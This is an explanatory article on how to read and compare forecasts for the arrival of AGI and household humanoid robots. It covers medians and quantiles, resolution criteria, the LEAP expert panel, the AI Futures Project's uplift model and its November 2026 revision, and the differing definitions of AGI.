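# When AGI and household humanoid robots are predicted to arrive, and how to compare the forecasts

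## What does a forecast date state?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work, though forecasters set different thresholds for it. A household humanoid robot is a roughly human-shaped machine sold to do varied chores in private homes. Companies, researchers, forecasting platforms and banks publish predicted arrival dates for one or the other, and these dates differ by decades.

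In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to the Mint profile *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. That spring the median expert on a large panel answered 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The gap for robots is just as wide. 1X's *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) opened orders for the company's humanoid, with the first deliveries due in 2026, while Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) projected mass ownership for 2060.

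Some of this is real disagreement about how fast the technology will move. But robots could go on sale in 2026 and reach a large share of the world's homes in 2060, so both dates could be right. It is harder to tell whether Hassabis and the panel disagree, and by how much, because he gave no probability for his range and the panel used a different definition.

### A year stands for a spread of years

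A published date, such as 2034, is one point from a forecaster's probability distribution for when a machine will arrive. At least implicitly, the forecaster assigns some chance to next year, some to the year after, and so on, with the remainder for "much later, or never".

At the end of 2026, a hypothetical forecaster considers when a robot that can empty a dishwasher without human help will go on sale in the United States.

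| By the end of | Chance that it has happened | Average chance added per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 5% |
| 2030 | 25% | 7.5% |
| 2034 | 50% | 6.3% |
| 2045 | 75% | 2.3% |
| 2070 | 90% | 0.6% |

The middle column is cumulative, so each figure includes all those above it. The median is the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, here 2034. The forecaster thinks shops are as likely as not to have such a robot by the end of that year. Other quantiles are defined the same way for other percentages. The 10% year is 2028, the 25% year is 2030 and the 75% year is 2045.

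Two quantiles mark off an interval. The 50% interval runs from 2030 to 2045, and the 80% interval, which leaves out a tenth at each end, runs from 2028 to 2070. The final tenth lies beyond 2070 and includes the possibility that nobody ever sells such a robot. (This is one reason forecasters prefer medians to averages. There is no way to average in a "never", whereas the median exists as long as the column gets to 50%.)

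From these numbers, one journalist could write "could be here by 2028" and another "probably not this decade", and both would be correct. Real forecasts can also be reported in different ways. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that in February 2026 users of the forecasting platform Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. A journalist can present either year in a headline as "the Metaculus date".

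A third possible headline date is the mode, the single most likely year. In the invented table, probability accumulates fastest in 2029 and 2030, so the mode falls there, four or five years before the median. Distributions for new technology usually have this lopsided shape because an event can come only a few years sooner than expected but many decades later. A forecaster can therefore name a most likely year and still think the event is quite unlikely to have happened by then.

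Confusing the mode with the median has already led to inaccurate news reports. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario built around a year close to its authors' mode. When the group released a new model months later, several newspapers compared the old modal year with the new model's median-based results and reported a large shift to later dates. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the errors and gives like-for-like figures. The median of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, had moved from 2028 to December 2030, which is a real change but a smaller one than counting from 2027 would suggest.

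So far, "median" has meant the halfway point of one person's uncertainty, but it can also mean the middle answer in a group. Metaculus builds its community prediction from the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones, and the expert panel's 2050 is the halfway year given by the middle expert. Suppose three forecasters have medians of 2030, 2034 and 2060. The group's median is 2034, and would stay 2034 if the third forecaster changed 2060 to 2200. A group median therefore doesn't show how much the forecasters disagree, and an interval printed beside it may describe the middle forecaster's own uncertainty rather than the spread between forecasters.

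### What a complete forecast contains

The event in the invented table is too vague. "Can empty a dishwasher without human help" might describe a robot that did it once, in its maker's test kitchen, with plastic plates. Two people could agree on every percentage in the table and later disagree about whether the event had happened.

Forecasting platforms deal with this through resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tells question writers to define their terms, work through borderline cases and leave as little as possible to later judgment. It also recommends checking whether a true clairvoyant could answer the question without asking what it meant, a test it credits to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments. The guide gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not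 supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that does poorly on this test. "When will home robots arrive?" would do no better. The guide recommends replacing a vague question with several specific ones.

A repaired version of the dishwasher forecast might read: as of 31 December 2026, a 50% chance that by the end of 2034 a shop in the United States will sell, for under $20,000, a robot that empties the dishwasher unaided in at least 95 of 100 unfamiliar kitchens, provided that no law keeps such robots out of homes. (An honest forecaster would now have to redo the table, because the stricter wording pushes every year back.) It has six parts:

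- The event, meaning what has to happen. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from a forecasting company, uses the example of the robotaxi firm Waymo "expanding" to London, which could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, months apart.
- The threshold, meaning how well, how often and at what price. The expert panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Hassabis's has to have the full cognitive range of the human brain. No universally accepted test exists, as Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) points out.
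- The place. This matters little for software and a lot for robots, which need shipping, repairs and local approval. 1X planned to begin with the United States and reach other markets from 2027.
- The probability. In June 2025 Hassabis put the chance of AGI in the next five to ten years at about 50%, according to Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*, a Turkish newspaper's account of an interview. Even that leaves open whether the 50% belongs to year five or year ten. By April 2026 he was speaking of a "very good chance" within five years, in an interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, and one listener may hear 60% in those words where another hears 90%.
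- The conditions. A conditional forecast holds only if something else is assumed. The panel's 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100 at all, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%.
- The day on which the forecaster made it. "Five years away" slides forward with the calendar, and people change their minds. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, an essay by a cognitive scientist who expects no AGI this decade, sets Hassabis's "5 to 10 years" of January 2026 beside his "2030 plus or minus a year" from a few months later.

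Most published dates lack at least two of these parts, and headlines tend to omit more. In its checklist for new questions, Metaculus has question writers check whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria underneath it, and the same check is useful for news stories. For example, two to three years from October 2026 is October 2028 to October 2029, but the Tom's Guide headline gave only 2028.

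### Four stages of arrival

Of the six parts, the event probably causes the most confusion, because "arrive" covers at least four different things. A dishwasher shows them well.

A dishwasher is at the first stage, demonstrated, when an inventor's machine washes a rack of plates in front of a crowd. It is on sale when anyone with the money can order one and have it delivered. It is dependable when an ordinary family can leave it running every night and find clean plates in the morning, with no engineer in the house. It is common when a stated share of households own one, such as half the homes in a named country. Dishwashers took decades to get from the first stage to the last.

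The stages need not come in that order. A company can sell a machine well before it is dependable, and teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely for all or part of a task, makes this possible for home robots. An owner of NEO can book what 1X calls an Expert (a "teleoperator" in The Robot Report, a trade publication) to guide the robot through a chore it does not know. The robot "still needs help", according to the headline of Merritt (2026), *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*. In an early press trial, NEO took more than a minute to get a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to deal with one piece of clothing, and a person wearing a virtual-reality headset was steering it throughout, according to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a November 2026 report by the Czech technology site SMARTmania. A video of that trial with the operator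 out of shot would look like a demonstration of a robot doing housework, but it would be very weak evidence of what the robot can do unaided.

Teleoperation is also the reason "dependable" has to mean unaided. A robot controlled by a skilled person might well do every chore, and that would be enough for some buyers. But they would be hiring remote labor, with its limits on price and privacy, and a forecaster would learn more about the robot's hands than about its AI from its success.

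AGI goes through the same stages, with different gaps. The first two can be months apart if a laboratory demonstrates a system internally and holds it back for safety or business reasons. Dependability is a separate stage for software too. The Decoder reports that Hassabis describes current systems as "jagged intelligences" that can do amazing things when a question is put one way and fail at elementary things when the wording changes slightly. The expert panel's definition requires a commercially available system, a high standard of work and a cap on cost, so the panel's 2050 date is for a system that is on sale and fairly dependable. A date for the first demonstration would presumably be earlier.

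AGI and household robots differ most in the last step, from being on sale to being common. Once a capable program exists, its owner can copy it and offer it over the internet to people who already have phones and computers. A robot maker has to build each robot from motors, batteries and sensors, deliver it, and arrange repairs when it breaks. Software has limits too, because each user takes up computing capacity and firms need time to reorganize their work around a new tool. Still, AGI could go from on sale to common in a year or two, while robots would need a manufacturing industry that hardly exists yet. Comparing the date AGI goes on sale with the date robots become common therefore exaggerates how far robots are behind.

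### Targets, projections and earliest dates

Many of the dates in circulation are not forecasts at all, in the sense of someone's honest probability for an event.

Some forecast dates are company targets. 1X (2026) announced in April that its California factory had started full-scale production, with first customer shipments "planned for 2026", capacity for 10,000 robots a year and plans to reach more than 100,000 by the end of 2027. A target states what a company intends to do, and the company has some control over whether it happens but also a reason to impress customers and investors. Targets are still evidence, and a working factory is much stronger evidence that robots will ship than a promotional film is. But the company can't guarantee that a robot it ships will cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. To turn a target into a forecast, someone has to estimate the probability that the company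 will meet it, ideally an outsider who has checked whether earlier targets were met.

A market projection calculates how large a market would become under an analyst's assumptions about prices, wages and demand. Bank of America analysts project that worldwide humanoid shipments, for factories as well as homes, will rise from 20,000 in 2025 to 10 million in 2035, which requires growth of 86% a year for ten years. At 60% a year, which would still be very fast, shipments in 2035 would be about 2.2 million. Even small changes in an assumption compound over ten years, and they compound far more over 35. The analysts write that the number of humanoids in operation "could reach" three billion by 2060, but they give no probability or interval. Fortune (2026) noted that reaching that number depends on overcoming technical, regulatory and economic hurdles that "no forecast can fully model". A projection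 is much more useful for showing what would have to be true for the market to grow that large than for providing a date to plan around.

A "no earlier than" statement gives a lower bound, but it is easy to misread as a predicted date. SMARTmania told its Czech readers that customers outside the United States would get NEO in 2027 at the earliest. This puts the probability of delivery before 2027 at about zero and leaves everything afterwards open, so it fits delivery in January 2027, in 2035, or never. People often drop the qualifier when they repeat such a statement, and "not before 2027" becomes "coming in 2027".

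## When do forecasters expect AGI, and how do they reach their dates?

The most recent dates from the heads of the large AI companies fall between 2027 and 2029. The median forecast from a large expert panel in spring 2026 was 2050. The AI Futures Project, the small group behind *AI 2027*, announced in November 2026 that an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027. Most forecasters reach their dates by judgment and publish no calculation. The AI Futures Project is an exception, and readers can reproduce the simple version of its model with a calculator.

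### Company leaders

Hassabis has publicly brought his AGI date forward. In December 2025 he told the news site Axios that AGI was five to ten years away, which means the end of 2030 to the end of 2035. By May 2026 he was suggesting 2030 or possibly sooner, according to Tom's Guide, and by October he had reached the two to three years already mentioned, meaning 2028 or 2029. In ten months, the near end of his range moved about two years earlier and the far end about six. The Free Press Journal (2026) notes that outlets attribute different figures to him in the months in between, including longer timelines from the Davos forum and a February summit in India.

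Part of his confidence comes from progress with agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. He thinks AGI also needs three things that are still missing: systems that keep learning after their training ends, memory that holds up over long tasks, and reasoning without elementary mistakes. His date therefore depends on somebody solving all three by 2029. He has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention, which is a reason to discount his tone a little, but not necessarily his date.

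Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has long given a 50% chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" by 2028. He means, roughly, an AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can do. That is a lower bar than Hassabis's, so the two may not disagree.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said at Davos in January 2025 that AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" would come within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal. That puts it between January 2027 and January 2028. At Davos a year later, he said the industry was six to twelve months from AI that handles most software engineering from start to finish, as Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports. That is a much narrower milestone than AGI, and the twelve months end in January 2027. Since then he has talked more about speed than about dates. On 12 September 2026 he published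 an essay asking the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

OpenAI has a target rather than a forecast. It aims to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, and says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Such a system need not be AGI, but many forecasters expect it to lead to AGI quickly because it could work on its own successor.

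Company leaders see AI systems months before the public does, which is a reason to trust their forecasts, but they also raise money on the expectations they create, which is a reason to suspect optimism. The record so far suggests that the bias is real but small. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that the leaders were slightly too optimistic over 18 months in which most other groups underestimated progress.

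### The expert panel

Every month, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments). Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It used the demanding definition of AGI described earlier, under which a commercial system has to beat 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all desk work, at a limited cost. The system is compared with professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as they get better with AI's help.

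Strictly, the panelists did not forecast when such a system would exist. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asked for the chance that before 2100 more than half of the panelists would *agree* that AGI existed, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. Experts argue, so agreement would probably come some time after the event. (A footnote in the institute's write-up describes the event differently, as AI beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Anyone who needs the exact wording should check the questionnaire.)

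The median expert gave this agreement an 80% chance of happening before 2100, with a median year of 2050. If it does happen, the median expert put a 25% chance on it happening by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The experts' 25% and 75% years are 26 years apart, while Hassabis's range spans one year, and their 25% year is a decade after his range.

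The panelists take AI seriously. When asked how important it will be by 2040, experts on average put the most weight, 35%, on AI being the technology of the century, comparable to electricity. They put another 24% on a technology of the millennium, like agriculture, and 11% on something comparable to the rise of humans. Someone can believe all this and still doubt that software will outdo a very good professional in *every* desk job by the 2030s.

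One of the panel's near-term forecasts was almost reached while the survey was still open. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the "time horizon" of AI on software tasks, which is the length of task AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. At 80% success, the time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth that the experts expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks. A single strong model doesn't refute a forecast for 2050, but it is a reason to treat that date as the panel's estimate in spring 2026, which the panel may well revise.

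In early September 2026, Metaculus users' median forecast for AGI was February 2033. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question described the event.

### Why some researchers expect it later

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who expects no AGI this decade, dismissed *AI 2027* as a work of fiction, according to *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's account of a *Guardian* article from January 2026. In the same article, Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, said that AI's performance is jagged and that a scenario like *AI 2027* would require many practical skills that hold up in the complexity of the real world. He also expects the world's enormous inertia to delay any complete change in society. A lack of practical skills could delay AGI itself, but inertia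 would mostly delay its widespread use, so someone could fully accept Murray's point about inertia and still expect the first AGI in 2029.

Coding has been the main test of the argument about practical skills. In October 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about the bottlenecks for coding agents, and Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work" (quoted in FutureSearch, 2025). FutureSearch had contributed to the *AI 2027* timeline forecast and had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as its co-authors expected.

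Progress in coding over the past year has weakened the sceptics' case. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that successive models beat the author's expectations, and that 50%-success time horizons doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025. But these large gains are on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. Much professional work isn't like that, and the sceptics' case is stronger there.

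Long dates have also come from people who were optimistic about the technology. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how fast the industry's supply of computation was growing. Her dates centered on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that her assumptions have mostly held up, but that the headline date now looks about twenty years too late. It places the current debate between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and attributes later dates to people who expect current methods to fail. That division seems a bit too neat, because a strict definition of AGI, such as LEAP's, can also produce a late date. But it does identify the main dispute, which is whether current methods will keep improving with more computation and better algorithms. Someone who thinks they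 will now has trouble justifying a date as late as 2060.

### A worked forecast: the AI Futures model

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project's method as of 16 August. The method starts with a milestone short of AGI, the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project then uses its full model to estimate how quickly such an AI would lead to something like AGI.

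The simple version needs only coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference. The quantity that grows is therefore uplift minus 1, the *extra* speed, and the authors assume that it doubles at a steady rate:

uplift after *t* months = 1 + (uplift now − 1) × 2^(*t* / doubling time)

Rearranging this gives the wait until uplift reaches the Automated Coder's level:

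months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(threshold − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs in August were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20x. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months at 5 months each.

| Date | Extra speed | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 1 | 2x |
| January 2027 | 2 | 3x |
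| June 2027 | 4 | 5x |
| November 2027 | 8 | 9x |
| April 2028 | 16 | 17x |
| May 2028 | 19 | 20x |

More than half of the increase comes in the last seven months. For most of the period, a company on this path would look like any company whose engineers had very good tools.

All three inputs are indirect estimates. For present uplift, Kokotajlo chose 2x by judging how far to trust three sources. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 averaged 4x, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labor as a whole. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the uplift.

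The doubling time depends even more on the Anthropic surveys. They showed uplift rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the extra speed beyond 1x grew from 0.25 to 3. That is a factor of 12, or about 3.6 doublings, one every two months. But the model behind the second figure was unusually strong for its date, and when the AI Futures Project corrected for this, it got a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened that to 5 months, deferring to colleagues who felt growth was slower. The two surveys are also not strictly comparable, because the 1.25x is a median among people chosen as heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4x is a geometric mean.

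The paper responds to the worry about optimistic staff by arguing that a bias affects the doubling time only if it has been growing. That holds if staff inflate their extra speed by a constant factor. If the true figures were half as large, 0.125 and 1.5, the ratio would still be 12. But the estimate of present uplift would still be too high, and the forecast is quite sensitive to that estimate.

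| Uplift now | Doubling time | Threshold | Doublings needed | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 4.2 | 42 months | March 2030 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 2.7 | 9 months | May 2027 |

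People would probably argue most about the threshold, but it affects the date least. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the full model's median figure, adds less than four months, while doubling the doubling time doubles the wait. Present uplift matters most when it is close to 1, because a small difference is then large relative to the gain. An engineer could hardly notice the difference between working 4% faster and 20% faster, but it moves the date by almost a year. The last two rows use the lowest and highest readings of present uplift, and their dates are nearly three years apart.

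The full model gives an earlier date than the simple one because it lets the doubling time shrink as the Automated Coder gets closer and accounts for AI speeding up AI research. A reader of the August update copied some figures for Kokotajlo's forecast from the AI Futures Project's website into the comments. In those figures, the uplift method had a median of October 2027 for the Automated Coder, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031.

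### Time horizons and revenue

Uplift is one of three ways the model can set how capable an Automated Coder has to be. The original method used METR's time horizons, on the idea that an AI that can finish long enough coding tasks can replace the people who do them. The model's developers acknowledge two weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows how long the tasks must be, or whether any finite length would be enough. People also disagree about whether the horizon doubles at a steady pace or each doubling comes faster than the last.

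An invented example shows how much the second disagreement matters. Suppose the horizon has to double ten times and the first doubling takes 4 months. At a steady pace, all ten doublings take 40 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 26 months, and if each takes 10% more, they take 64 months. In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, so a forecaster who expects that case doesn't need to decide how long a horizon AGI requires.

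The revenue method estimates how much the leading AI developer will earn by the time it has an Automated Coder. It relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and in August the index was rising by about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold annual growth. The median estimate for the current rate is lower, at five to seven times a year, because growth was expected to slow. If, for example, the developer had an Automated Coder once its revenue reached 30 times today's level, sixfold annual growth would get there in 1.9 years and tenfold growth in 1.5. Revenue is easy to observe but only loosely linked to coding ability.

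Each author weights the three methods, putting more weight on uplift than on either of the others (about half, for Kokotajlo), and the model combines them. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. It is a weak reason, because the same few people guessed the inputs for every method, and they concede that they may have leaned unconsciously toward their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he settled his own uplift inputs.

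### From automated coding to expert-level AI

An Automated Coder isn't AGI. It can write the software for an experiment, but people may still be better at deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill the group calls research taste. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. After that comes Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses "AGI" in its charts to mean this last milestone.

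According to the AI Futures Project's blog, how fast AI improves at research taste is by far the most important input for forecasting the stage after automated coding. Kokotajlo set it at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1, though Lifland raised his to 2.3 in August after seeing early results from an unpublished evaluation. The August version also accounts for the fact that a company has to train a new model before it benefits from a better algorithm, which makes very fast progress less likely. Kokotajlo's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was November 2028, about a year after the Automated Coder in the uplift version of his forecast.

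The forecasters then adjust the model's output by hand. Kokotajlo changed little. Lifland moved the Automated Coder later, partly because training data might become scarce and partly because an earlier model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone when his own instinct was 2030, and he now thinks his instinct was closer. But he shortened the later steps, since the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making computer hardware. Halstead thought the model's output was too certain, so he cut the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from almost 90% to 80%.

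All the August dates also assume that work goes *as fast as is technically feasible*, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. The group's earlier forecasts were unclear about this. Their supporting documents implied an allowance for slowdowns, while some of the authors assumed none, so comparisons with the older dates are slightly inexact. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. If the companies do slow down, AGI could arrive years after the model's date even if the model was right.

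### Objections to the extrapolation

A reader of the August update questioned whether AI can replace engineers just because it speeds them up. The Automated Coder test compares AI working without engineers to engineers working without AI. If one essential step still needs a person, a company without engineers produces nothing, no matter how much AI had sped up their work.

Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old speed. By a standard formula, uplift is then 1/(1 − *f*), so an uplift of 2x means AI does half the work, and 20x means it does 95%. At Kokotajlo's threshold of 20x, people would still be doing 5% of the work, which the company might be unable to do without.

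The reply in the AI Futures Project's comments was that AI is gradually taking over coding and will eventually do all of it, so uplift is a fair proxy for how close that point is. The full model builds in that endpoint, since its curve for the share of coding tasks AI can do would level off at 105% and so passes 100% at a finite level of ability. The reader was not fully persuaded, and pointed out that a programmer handing AI a planned component differs from a manager asking it for a finished product. He later added that the error could go either way, because managers might go straight to AI well before engineers reach 32x.

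In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR researcher Thomas Kwa objected to the complexity of the AI Futures model. In February that model had 33 inputs, and changing only the one that governs whether time horizons accelerate could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built an alternative with eight inputs and no time horizons. It assumes that AI's share of research work rises along an S-shaped curve as models improve, without reaching 100%. In the median run, AI does 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

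Kwa spent about 15 hours on this and calls the inputs educated guesses. Such a model is also hard to test against the past, since AI automated very little research before 2025. Still, his assumptions were deliberately cautious, and he concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone slows it down. His criticism therefore casts more doubt on the precision of the AI Futures dates than on their general direction. The August update addressed part of his criticism by giving uplift more weight than time horizons.

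Other readers trusted the revenue method least. One argued that much of AI companies' revenue in 2026 comes from corporate trials and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers, and that it could keep growing even if the technology stopped improving. Competition could also keep revenue down while the technology improved quickly. The authors had conceded that revenue depends on more than capability, and they tried to account for this in their choice of inputs.

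### The November 2026 revision

The August forecast lasted less than three months. On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Since October 2025 the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. Staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

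Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of 1.7. That is a far bigger effect than a 1.7x speedup in coding, because faster coding removes only one of the delays in research. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, an acceleration this large by November had less than a 4% chance.

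New extrapolations gave different dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave a date by late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Rerunning the old model and keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's finding produced a median of February 2027. This median deserves less weight than the other dates because it rests on a small share of futures that the model had considered unlikely, and the model's error has not yet been explained.

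They concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the author. According to a reader's comment, Kokotajlo had put it at 23% in August.

| Forecaster and event | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, AGI | 5–10 years (December 2025) | 2–3 years (October 2026) |
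| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | late 2029 (start of 2026) | mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Kokotajlo, Superhuman AI Researcher | December 2028 (August 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) |
| Lifland, Superhuman AI Researcher | about 2030 (before the METR report) | 2027 (November 2026) |

During 2025 the group's dates had been getting later, and Murray said in January 2026 that many other people had pushed theirs back too. The reversal began in the spring, when Kokotajlo brought his Automated Coder date forward by more than a year, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records. It is to the group's credit that it responds to evidence, but its dates have moved by a year or more in each direction within two years, and the current one could easily move as far again.

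The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the METR report, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Still, he would be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028, unless there is a slowdown. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he also argues that the forecasters should have updated sooner, because Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x six weeks earlier.

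The evidence is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details would help competitors go faster. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

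The forecast date depends heavily on the estimate of present uplift. Using the 12x from the staff reports in the simple formula, with Kokotajlo's other inputs, puts the Automated Coder four months away. Hardly anyone would accept 12x at face value, since people tend to overrate their own gains and coding speed is different from productivity across all research work. In August, Kokotajlo used his judgment to mark down a reported 4x to 2x. Marking down 12x leaves room for a much wider range of estimates, and outsiders cannot see most of the data that would narrow it.

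## How much do definitions explain the spread of AGI dates?

Forecasters do not all define AGI the same way, so even full access to Anthropic's data would not make them agree on a date. In late October 2026, Metaculus users had a median of September 2027 for a weak version of AGI and November 2030 for a stricter one, a difference of about three years. That is a small part of the total spread, since people who use nearly the same definition can differ by more than a decade.

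### Five ways in which definitions differ

A graduate student named Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology, according to Kahn (2026) in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* The term became popular only after Shane Legg coined it independently a few years later, and no single definition became standard. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, and a Google DeepMind team that included Legg each built a definition from ten mental abilities. Companies have written looser definitions. Anthropic wrote one for what it calls "powerful AI", which it expected in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

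| Definition | Tasks | Human standard | Cost limit | Physical work | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | None | Not stated | OpenAI's nonprofit board, by early reports |
| OpenAI's contract with Microsoft (2023) | Anything that can earn $100 billion in profit | None | Implied by profit | No | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2026) | All ten faculties | Median adult with secondary education or more | None | No | Test results |
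| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Ten abilities, weighted equally | Well-educated adult | None | No | Test results |
| Anthropic's "powerful AI" (2025) | Intellectual work in most disciplines | Nobel Prize winners | None | No | Not stated |
| LEAP (2026) | Nearly all desk work | 90th-percentile professional | Five times human labor | No | Majority of the panel |
| Metaculus, stricter question | Four tests | Varies by test | None | Yes | Developers or a committee |

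Small differences in the breadth of a definition can change whether a system counts as AGI. An AI that excelled at nine mental abilities but couldn't form lasting memories at all would score 90% under the Hendrycks scheme, which gives each ability a tenth of the total, and would seem close to AGI. It would fail under DeepMind's framework, which requires an AGI to match the median person on every faculty. On the Hendrycks test, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. As an example of a narrow definition, *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some current models are already a kind of AGI. Her example, that Claude codes about as well as the company's top engineers, covers only one occupation.

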